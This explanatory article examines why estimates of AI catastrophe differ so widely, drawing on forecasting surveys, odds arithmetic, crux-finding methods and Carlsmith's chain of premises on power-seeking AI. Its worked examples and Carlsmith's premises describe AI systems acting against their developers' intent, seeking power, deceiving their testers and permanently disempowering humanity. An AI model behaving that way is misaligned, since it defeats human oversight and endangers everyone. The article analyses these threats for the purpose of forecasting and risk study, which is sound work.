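# Locating the cruxes behind divergent estimates of AI catastrophe

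## How far estimates of AI catastrophe differ, and what a crux is

Estimates of AI catastrophe are the probabilities that people give to very bad outcomes of artificial intelligence (AI), such as human extinction, the death of a large part of humanity, or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers, forecasters and company staff state these estimates publicly, often calling them p(doom), for "probability of doom". No such catastrophe has happened, so past frequencies are little help and each estimate is a judgment. Informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Locating the cruxes of such a disagreement means finding out which beliefs account for the difference between two estimates, and what events or evidence would be needed to bring them closer.

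### The spread in 2026

The most tightly defined figures of 2026 appear in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) post on a survey that ran from May 19 to June 10. FRI asked AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions) about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The overall medians in the first two rows below come from Insider.gr, a Greek news site relaying Bloomberg. The other two rows come from FRI's post and assume slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030.

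| Median forecast of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median estimates of experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of two or three, but estimates within a single profession vary far more. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, surveyed a new sample in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The survey's best-known question concerns the probability, with no deadline, that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek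 lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The commentator Richard Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. In the previous round, from 2023, the median was 5% and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, as Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

There are reasons to treat the AI Impacts numbers with caution. Portfolio notes that only about one in ten invited researchers replied, and that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they appeared. But these limitations don't explain away the width of the range. People who publish at the same conferences answered the same question, and the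 upper quartile of their answers was 25 times the lower quartile.

Individual researchers give higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on a series of interviews. The mathematician Klainerman gives no number in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and calls it irresponsible to predict that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work) will soon kill everyone.

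Hubinger's disagreement with the FRI panel is larger than the difference between their percentages. He puts the chance of extinction in the decade from 2026 at more than 10%. The panel forecast the death of 10% of humanity by 2050, which is a much broader outcome with a much later deadline. Someone with the median expert's beliefs would therefore have to give Hubinger's outcome less than 2%, and someone with the median superforecaster's beliefs less than 0.88%.

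A looser definition of catastrophe raises the estimates. In a late 2025 study reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to lead to a catastrophe by 2030, where a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. The FRI experts' median for the same year is 0.3%, and much of the difference must come from the definitions rather than from different views of AI.

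### Probability, odds and log-odds

In an invented example, a company that builds AI systems (the developer) and an independent reviewer of its safety work each estimate the chance that AI causes at least one million deaths by 2040. The developer estimates 0.4% and the reviewer estimates 9%.

A probability for a one-off event is a degree of confidence, which one can test by checking how often claims given that probability come true. If the reviewer and the developer are both well calibrated, about nine in every hundred claims that she puts at 9% will come true, as will about four in every thousand that the developer puts at 0.4%.

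A conditional probability, written P(U|C), is the probability of U, the outcome in dispute (the ultimate question), if a condition C is true. The last two rows of the table are conditional probabilities in which U is the catastrophe by 2100. The median expert's P(U|C) is 2% if C is slow progress and 10% if C is rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute uses "slow" for a world in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and "rapid" for one in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

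An overall estimate is the average of the conditional estimates, each weighted by how likely its condition is. Suppose that progress can only be slow or rapid, and that two people both accept the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid progress. One of them thinks the two speeds are equally likely, so her overall estimate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%. The other gives rapid progress a one in ten chance, so his is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. They agree on how dangerous each world would be and disagree only about the speed of AI progress, so an argument about engineered viruses, for example, would not bring their estimates closer together.

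People do not always say whether their estimate is conditional. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, distinguish p(doom) from p(doom|TAI), the probability of extinction given that transformative AI arrives. They define transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. Someone who thinks such AI is 50% likely to arrive this century, and extinction 10% likely if it does, could truthfully answer "10%" if she means the conditional probability or "5%" if she means the unconditional one (leaving aside extinction caused by less capable AI).

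Odds express a probability p as p/(1−p), the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The developer's 0.4% is 0.004/0.996, or about 1 to 249. The reviewer's 9% is 0.09/0.91, or about 1 to 10. Her odds are about 25 times the developer's.

Odds are useful here because evidence multiplies them. If a finding is three times as likely in a world heading for the catastrophe as in one that is not, it triples the odds that anyone who accepts it gives to the catastrophe, whatever those odds were before. Taking logarithms gives log-odds and turns the multiplication into addition. In base 10, the developer's log-odds are −2.396 and the reviewer's are −1.005, a distance of 1.391. The finding adds 0.477 to both, so the distance stays the same.

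The same finding moves the developer's estimate from 0.4% to 1.2% and the reviewer's from 9% to about 23%. Both gave the finding exactly the same weight, even though the developer's estimate rose by far fewer percentage points. Their estimates remain as far apart in log-odds as before, and no amount of evidence that they share and interpret the same way would narrow that gap.

The original gap between 0.4% and 9% is also large when measured in log-odds, even though both estimates are low and less than nine percentage points apart. Another increase of the same size in log-odds would take the reviewer from 9% to 71%.

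### What makes a question a crux

A crux of a disagreement is a claim or question that, if settled, would change at least one party's estimate. To test whether a question is a crux, we can ask each party for two probabilities of catastrophe, one assuming the answer is yes and one assuming it is no. If each party's two probabilities are the same, the question is not a crux for them, even if they have argued about it for years.

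Machine consciousness shows how this can happen. Klainerman spends several paragraphs on whether a machine could have a mind, and compares talk of consciousness "emerging" from complexity to an appeal to the hand of God. Growiec and Prettner hold that an AI takeover requires only a conflict between the AI's objectives and those of humans, not consciousness or hostility. The invented developer's estimate of 0.4% is based on confidence in its safeguards, while the invented reviewer's 9% is based on what AI systems can do and who might misuse them. Learning for certain whether machines can be conscious would change neither estimate. The question may well be important for other reasons, but it doesn't explain why these two estimates differ.

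By comparison, a question about misuse, again with invented answers, is a crux for both parties: will an independent trial show by the end of 2028 that a publicly available AI model gives untrained people substantial help in making a dangerous virus? The developer's estimate would move to 2% on a yes and 0.3% on a no, and the reviewer's would move to 12% or 5%. Neither has stated how likely a yes is, but we can work it out, because each party's estimate today has to be the weighted average of their two conditional ones. The developer must think a yes about 6% likely, and the reviewer about 57%. They therefore disagree more about how the trial would come out than about what its result would mean.

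A question can be a crux for only one side. Klainerman's skepticism rests partly on the claim that existing systems are nowhere near accelerating their own general intelligence in a self-sustaining way. A convincing demonstration of such acceleration would presumably remove one reason for his skepticism, but someone who already expects it would learn little from it.

It is harder to spot a question that matters a great deal to both sides but does not explain why they differ. The date of AGI is the obvious candidate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does come, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The superforecasters expect AGI slightly sooner,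 yet they give about half the experts' probability of catastrophe by 2100. Faster progress would raise people's estimates, as the table shows for the experts, but different expected dates cannot explain the gap between the two groups' medians.

Both groups also think AI will probably do serious damage. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs 100 billion dollars by 2050, and found median probabilities of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. The experts become the more pessimistic group only when the death toll rises to a tenth of humanity, which is more than ten million times as many people. The disagreement is therefore more likely to be about whether harm would grow from the first level to the second. The forecasters' written reasons support this, since some expected warning events to bring protective laws before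 a catastrophe could reach that size. Whether governments would react in time is a much better candidate for a crux than the date of AGI, but it is only a candidate, because the medians of two groups do not show how any one person's beliefs depend on each other.

### What knowing the source of a gap is good for

Some observers doubt that these numbers are worth discussing. Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times in September 2026, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford wonders whether the ritual of exchanging estimates starts serious conversations or helps people avoid them. The complaint is fair when people exchange only figures, because the developer's 0.4% and the reviewer's 9% don't show why the two disagree.

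Once the developer and the reviewer know why their estimates differ, they can work out what to do next. If the developer has run tests that the reviewer has never seen, the reviewer should ask for the data, because further debate is pointless until she has it. If one of them left out a route to the outcome or counted the same safeguard twice, they should fix the model, which may change the estimate a lot in an afternoon. They can't settle by argument how governments would respond to a first serious incident, but they can each write down what they expect and wait for the event. They may also start from different views of how often new technologies lead to mass death, and nothing likely to happen in the next few years would change either view much. In that case they may have to accept the difference, and anyone who relies on their estimates has to plan for both.

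In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 22 people in two groups for an eight-week adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. The "skeptical" group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100 at 0.12%, and the "concerned" group put it at 20%. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how they worked through their disagreement and searched for the questions resolving by 2030 that would change their beliefs the most.

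In outline, the parties first check that both estimates answer the same question. They then split each estimate into the same conditional steps and look for errors introduced by the split. Where the steps differ, they ask how much of the difference comes from evidence and how much from their prior beliefs, and they allow for the chance that the argument behind an estimate is wrong. They turn the remaining disagreement into questions that events can settle, write down how either answer would change their estimates, and score the answers as they come in.

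## Checking that two figures answer the same question

Two people with identical beliefs about AI can give very different probabilities of catastrophe if they have different questions in mind. Before the developer and the reviewer look for cruxes, each should write out in full the question that their number answers. They can then compare the two questions on these points:

- the outcome (extinction, collapse, loss of human control, or a number of deaths)
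- the deadline, and the date from which the period runs
- what counts as caused by AI
- whether the figure assumes that society responds or that safeguards work
- whether it is one person's view, a median or a mean
- the form in which people gave their answers

### The outcome

Researchers define "existential catastrophe" in different ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes anything that permanently keeps humanity from its full potential, such as a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study used a narrower definition, given in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues). It requires either human extinction or a collapse that begins before 2100 and lasts at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Someone who expects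 AI to help a dictator rule billions of people forever would give a high probability under the first definition and possibly a very low one under the second.

One concerned participant in the 2023 study lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to scenarios in which AI takes over but humans don't immediately die out. They now put about 10% on a takeover without extinction. If the question had been about loss of human control, their answer would presumably have stayed near 65%.

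A skeptical participant started at 0.1%, then reread the definition and noticed that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last humans died in 2120 or 2220. Partly for that reason, they raised their estimate to 0.3%. They later lowered it to 0.2%, partly because they worked out that a $1 trillion world economy would mean the death of at least 85% or so of the population.

Mixing outcomes can also exaggerate the gap between groups. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Comparing the experts' figure for catastrophe with the superforecasters' figure for extinction makes the groups seem to differ by a factor of about 32. When the outcome is the same, they differ by a factor of about six for catastrophe and eight for extinction.

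### The deadline

The reviewer's invented 9% covers the 14 years from 2026 to 2040. A colleague who gives 39% for the same outcome by 2100, which is 74 years away, may agree with her completely.

To see why, assume that the risk is the same every year. The reviewer gives humanity a 91% chance of getting through 14 years without the catastrophe. The chance of getting through any one year is then the fourteenth root of 0.91, or about 0.9933, which is a yearly risk of about 0.67%. The chance of getting through 74 years is 0.91^(74/14), or about 0.61, so the risk by 2100 is about 39%. (Simply multiplying 9% by 74/14 gives 48%, which is too high because it counts worlds in which the catastrophe happens more than once.)

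The same calculation turns the developer's 0.4% by 2040 into about 2.1% by 2100. Comparing the original 0.4% with the colleague's 39% would make the gap look nearly a hundredfold, when it is about twentyfold.

The conversion assumes a constant yearly risk, which people who work on AI risk often have reasons to reject. If AI systems become more dangerous as they become more capable, the later years carry more risk than the early ones, and 9% by 2040 could correspond to far more than 39% by 2100. If the danger comes mostly in the years when AI first overtakes people, a world that survives those years is fairly safe, and 9% by 2040 might correspond to only 12% by 2100. The conversion can show that two figures might be compatible, but the reviewer has to ask her colleague for a figure for 2040 to find out whether they are.

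### What counts as caused by AI

If terrorists use an AI model to design a virus, some people will call the result an AI catastrophe and others bioterrorism. In the 2023 study, the forecasters also estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years. A catastrophe counted as caused by AI if it "would not have occurred without post-2022 developments of AI technology".

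A skeptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake pointed out how many events this wording covers. A virus made with AI would probably count, and so would a nuclear war that broke out because AI had shifted the balance of power. Blake expected AI to be so widespread by the end of the century that almost no disaster on that scale, except an asteroid strike, would happen without it. Blake put the probability of such a disaster at 1.5% and of existential catastrophe at 0.2%. The lower death toll required for the first explains part of the difference, but Blake also called the wording about causes critical. If the question had required an AI system itself to do the killing, Blake could have given a lower number while holding the same beliefs about the future.

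A developer's figure may cover only the risk from its own models. If five developers each put that risk at 0.4%, and the risks are independent, the total is about 2%. A reviewer estimating the risk from all AI could accept all five figures and still give an answer about five times as high as any of them.

### Whether society responds and safeguards work

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, reports two probability estimates from the same experts for each risk. One assumes business as usual, with no further measures aimed specifically at AI, and the other assumes that organizations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average probability of catastrophe by 2030 was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with the efforts.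 For competition between developers or states, the averages were 16.6% and 7%. Two readers who each remembered only one set of figures would mistake the difference for a disagreement among experts.

Even the figures that assume mitigation may answer different questions. The researchers kept the description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

An unconditional forecast should include the chance that governments act, but people can forget this. One concerned participant in the 2023 study lowered their estimate from 21% to 18% after realizing that their model had left out regulation.

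A developer is more likely to make the opposite mistake and quote a figure that holds only if its safeguards work. Suppose, unlike in the main example, that the developer's 0.4% is such a figure. Suppose the developer also believes that its safeguards have a one in five chance of failing, and that the risk is 10% if they do. Its overall estimate should then be 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.3%. That is nearly six times the published number, and the reviewer can reach it without disputing any of the developer's beliefs.

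### One person, a median or a mean

At the end of the 2023 study, the concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe was 20% and its mean was 23.8%, so for that group it matters little which one we use. The skeptics' median was 0.12% and their mean was 0.46%. The groups therefore differ by a factor of 167 if we compare medians and 52 if we compare means.

The skeptics' mean is so much higher than their median because their answers ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, and the four highest of the eleven account for 90% of the mean. We can't learn much about particular people from either average. The most worried skeptic (2%) and the least worried member of the concerned group (2.4%) nearly agreed.

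### The form of the answer

The format in which people answer can also change their estimates, and this seems especially true for small probabilities. In a survey of the public connected with its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that answers depended on whether people gave a probability or odds. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, recalled that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it had probably distorted the tournament less, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more fluent in probabilities. That is a plausible guess, but the employee added that forecasting low probabilities is "very little studied".

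In the 2023 study, practised forecasters also seemed to have trouble with small numbers. One skeptic's answers to a series of questions about the steps to catastrophe implied a probability about a hundredth of the one they had given directly. They said they had been "hedging up", partly because they disliked forecasting 0% and felt they shouldn't use so many digits. Another said, while moving a decimal point, that there was very little logic behind the change. A third blamed a typing error for a first forecast that Rosenberg and colleagues list as a thousandth of the corrected one. One page of the forecasting platform displayed Blake's entry of 1.5% as 2%.

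Slips like these would make little difference to someone who thinks the risk is 30%, but for someone who thinks it is 0.1%, they can be as large as the disagreement the parties are trying to explain. A quick check is to ask for any figure below 1% in a second form. The developer's 0.4% is 1 in 250, and if the developer finds 1 in 250 too high or too low, the 0.4% was never a considered estimate. A comment on the institute's plan to *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* also proposes giving less weight to forecasters who handle small probabilities badly, to see how the tournament's results would change.

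### A much lower threshold for catastrophe

In 2026 the Australian news site IDM put the MIT study's headline result, a chance of catastrophe above 10% for most of the 24 risks, beside the 3% chance of human extinction that the experts gave in the 2022 tournament. Both figures are accurate, but they differ on most of the points in the checklist, so they don't by themselves show that the first panel was far more alarmed than the second, as a reader could easily conclude.

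The MIT study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. The experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm, the highest of which was "catastrophic". A risk could reach that level by causing a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage, but it could also do so without any deaths or financial loss, since the examples in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* include the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths for a catastrophe and higher for extinction.

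The financial threshold is particularly low. The researchers first set it at $10 billion and raised it after a pilot because some AI risks already seemed to cause more damage than that every year. The superforecasters' 70% for an event with the same financial threshold showed that people can expect damage on that scale without expecting mass death. So the Delphi panel's answers don't show that its members would give extinction a high probability.

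The experts may still have been more worried than most. They rated only the risks in their own fields, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually concerned about it, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges. The published figures are also means, so a few very high answers can raise them.

The 24 figures also do not give an overall probability of catastrophe, which depends on how correlated the risks are. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. If the catastrophes always occurred together, the overall chance would be no higher than that of the most likely risk, 21.5%. The researchers did not ask for the overall probability, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated.

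### How much of the gap survives

In the 2023 study, the skeptical and concerned groups used the same written definition and deadline, so differences in either can't explain why the skeptics ended at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20%. At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also surveyed both groups about a wider range of outcomes, and the answers show how much the gap depends on the question.

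| Outcome | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Humans deliberately use AI to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |
| Any of six bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of the six between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any of the six between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
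| Any of the six in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The six bad outcomes are the three kinds of extinction in the table, the loss of more than half the population, and two kinds of severe decline in human well-being (one through deliberate misuse of AI, the other without human intent). The last row is 100% minus each group's median for none of them happening. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to more than 30% because medians of answers to separate questions need not add up.

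The groups' estimates of the probability that AI will intentionally cause extinction this century differ by a factor of more than 100. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, their estimates differ by a factor of less than five. When the period is extended to 1,000 years, they nearly agree. Most of the narrowing therefore comes from asking about a wider set of outcomes, and the rest comes from asking about a longer period.

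The longer period matters because the skeptics expect most of the trouble after 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median year was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 in the skeptical group, and three of the eleven skeptics answered "never". (Some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad.) The two groups gave similar chances that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group), so doubt about the arrival of powerful AI doesn't explain the gap. But the skeptics thought it much more likely that people would develop such AI and then not deploy it widely, with a median of 20.4% against the concerned group's 4%.

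These answers also show that assuming a constant yearly risk can mislead. At a constant rate, the concerned group's 35% before 2100 would imply a risk of more than 99% over 1,000 years, but the group's answer was 40%. Its members evidently think that if humanity gets through this century, it will probably be safe from AI for a very long time.

The near-agreement over 1,000 years is weaker than it looks. The skeptics' medians for the two declines in well-being by 2100 are 4% and 2.5%, far above their medians for any kind of extinction. The concerned group's medians for the same declines are 2% and 1%, far below its 12% for extinction intentionally caused by AI. So when the skeptics imagine things going badly, they mostly imagine people surviving in misery, while the concerned group mostly imagines extinction. Someone who regards extinction as far worse than a miserable future would still see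 a large disagreement between them.

The forecasts of AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100 are a stricter test, because they keep the same deadline but don't depend on whether a few people would survive in remote places. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. The ratio between the medians falls from 167 to 32, although the difference in percentage points grows from about 20 to 31. In log-odds, the difference shrinks from 2.3 to 1.7. The groups still disagree widely about how likely AI is to kill most people this century.

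## Splitting both figures into the same conditional steps

When two people give different probabilities for the same question, they can look for the steps in their estimates where they disagree. Several things have to happen before AI can kill a million people, and people with very different overall probabilities may agree about most of them.

The procedure is simple:

1. The parties agree on a chain of steps that together lead to the outcome.
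2. Each party estimates the probability of every step, assuming that all the earlier ones have happened.
3. Each party multiplies their own estimates together.
4. Each compares the product with the figure they first gave, and looks for the reason if the two differ.
5. The parties put their estimates side by side and see which steps account for the gap.

It is best if they don't see each other's numbers before the last step, since people tend to drift towards a figure they have just read.

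### The product formula

For a chain of four steps, C₁ to C₄, the probability of the outcome U is

P(U) = P(C₁) × P(C₂|C₁) × P(C₃|C₁,C₂) × P(C₄|C₁,C₂,C₃)

This holds if U happens whenever all four steps do, and never otherwise. If U can also happen another way, the product is only a lower bound.

The steps don't have to be independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about its own, shorter chain from a civilization-scale catastrophe to an existential one. The conditional estimates account for any dependence between the steps. For example, a system already working against its developers may be good at getting around safeguards, so the probability that safeguards fail has to be the probability that they fail against such a system. A developer's reported failure rate from everyday use may understate that probability.

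Both parties must understand each step in the same way, and the chain of steps must have room for their main reasons. To check this, they can use the podcast host Liron Shapira's Doom Train, a list of objections whose "stops" are the points at which people leave the argument for a high p(doom). An audience went through eleven of them at Manifest 2026, a gathering of forecasters and AI researchers. The parties can each mark the objections they hold and check that every one has a place in the chain. For instance, "AI won't be a physical threat" belongs with the size of the harm, and "We have a safe AI development process" belongs with the safeguards. The list has no probabilities, and some entries, such as "No consciousness", may not fit any step. An objection that fits nowhere suggests that either the chain is missing something or the objection isn't a crux.

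### The invented figures, step by step

The invented developer and reviewer agree on four steps, all by 2040: an AI system capable of causing a million deaths exists; it acts against its developers' intent, either by itself or because someone misuses it; safeguards fail to stop it; and the harm reaches a million deaths. Their estimates are as follows.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Developer | Reviewer | Ratio | Share of the gap |
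|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capable system exists | 80% | 90% | 1.125 | 4% |
| It acts against its developers' intent | 20% | 40% | 2 | 22% |
| Safeguards fail | 10% | 50% | 5 | 52% |
| The harm reaches the threshold | 25% | 50% | 2 | 22% |
| Product | 0.4% | 9% | 22.5 | 100% |

Both products match the figures the parties started with. The reviewer's total is 22.5 times the developer's, and the four ratios multiply to exactly that number.

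The logarithms of the ratios add up, so we can use them to give each step a share of the gap. The share of a step is

log(reviewer's estimate of the step ÷ developer's estimate of the step) ÷ log(reviewer's total ÷ developer's total)

The base-10 logarithms of the four ratios are 0.051, 0.301, 0.699 and 0.301, which add up to 1.352. The safeguards account for 0.699/1.352, or about 52% of the gap. Any other base would give the same shares. The calculation uses logarithms of the probabilities rather than log-odds because the probabilities in a chain are multiplied together. The choice makes little difference for totals this small, as the gap in log-odds was 1.391.

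The main crux between the developer and the reviewer is whether safeguards would hold. Whether very capable AI is coming accounts for only 4% of their disagreement.

A swap test shows the same thing without logarithms. Each party replaces one of their own estimates with the other's, keeps the rest, and recalculates.

| Estimate swapped | Developer's total becomes | Reviewer's total becomes |
|---|---|---|
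| A capable system exists | 0.45% | 8% |
| It acts against its developers' intent | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| Safeguards fail | 2% | 1.8% |
| The harm reaches the threshold | 0.8% | 4.5% |

Replacing the developer's estimate for the safeguards with the reviewer's raises the developer's total from 0.4% to 2%. The reverse swap lowers the reviewer's total from 9% to 1.8%. No other swap changes either total nearly as much.

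The test replaces one number and keeps a person's other beliefs fixed, but real evidence may change several beliefs at once. If an outside team broke the developer's safeguards in an afternoon, the developer would presumably raise its estimate for that step. It might also doubt that it could contain the damage afterwards, and raise its estimate for the harm too. Once the parties know which swap matters most, they should ask each other what would persuade them to make it and what else they would then change.

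When we divide up the gap in percentage points, each step's share depends on the order in which we change the estimates. The gap is 8.6 points, and we can cross it by changing the developer's estimates to the reviewer's one at a time. If we change the safeguards estimate first, the total rises from 0.4% to 2%, so safeguards account for 1.6 points, or 19% of the gap. If we change it last, the total rises from 1.8% to 9%, so they account for 7.2 points, or 84%. The parties disagree about safeguards by a factor of five in both cases, but multiplying a larger number by five adds more points. In base-10 logarithms, multiplying by five always adds 0.699, so the order doesn't matter.

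Anyone who needs an answer in percentage points can average over all 24 possible orders. The safeguards then account for 47% of the gap, the system's behavior and the size of the harm for 24% each, and the existence of a capable system for 5%. These figures are close to the log shares but take much longer to work out.

### More than one path to the outcome

The four-step chain covers systems that act against their developers' intent. An army could also kill a million people with an AI system that works as its developers intended. The parties need a second chain for such cases. They multiply the probabilities within each chain, then add the two results.

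Suppose, unlike in the main example, that the developer also puts 0.3% on this military path and the reviewer 1%. Their totals rise to 0.7% and 10%. The gap is now 9.3 percentage points, with 8.6 from the original path and 0.7 from the military one. Percentage points work well for comparing paths because each path's contribution can be added to the others in any order. Within each path, the parties can go back to log shares.

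If two paths can occur in the same future, adding their probabilities counts that future twice. The usual remedy is to define the later path as the outcome happening *without* the earlier one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does this by adding the probability of an existential outcome with a civilization-scale catastrophe to the probability of one without, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. Anyone who leaves out the second term is assuming that its probability is zero and should say so.

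Growiec and Prettner give a formula with two paths that share their first steps:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the probability that it then takes over the important decisions, and p₃ the probability that its goals conflict with human well-being from the start. If they don't, p₄ is the probability that they go wrong later in a way that the AI doesn't correct. The factor (1 − p₃) prevents the two paths from overlapping by limiting the second to worlds in which the AI's goals were good to begin with.

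### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind is the work of Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. His premises all concern the period up to 2070, and each assumes the ones before it:

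1. **Timelines:** it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. **Incentives:** there are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. **Alignment difficulty:** it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. **High-impact failures:** some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion in damage (65%).
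5. **Disempowerment:** this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. **Catastrophe:** the loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. That total is not directly comparable with the figures from the 2023 study, because Carlsmith defines existential catastrophe more broadly, to include anything that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

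His reasons show what might change each number. He puts a 20% chance on incentives being weak, mainly because tasks that seem to need a planning agent may not need one. He finds alignment difficulty hard to judge because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless the systems actively deceive their testers. He doubts high-impact failures partly because he expects smaller incidents first, which would give people time to react. He also points out that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control.

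Carlsmith doesn't claim much precision. When he puts low and high values into the premises, the total runs from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. He also regards the product as a lower bound because it omits scenarios such as someone building a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for these.

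In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note announcing the change gives only the new total, so a reader who disagrees can't tell from it which premise he now considered more likely.

### Where other forecasters part from Carlsmith

Open Philanthropy also asked other people to review the report and assign probabilities to the same premises. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to 65%, from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Thorstad returned to the subject in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The forecasting company Good Judgment then asked 21 superforecasters to estimate the premises, and they gave their final answers in May 2023.

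| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
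| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

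The table leaves out an anonymous computer scientist, some of whose answers are ambiguous, and Nate Soares, who grouped the premises differently. All the estimates are at least three years old, and several of these people may have changed their minds since, especially about timelines.

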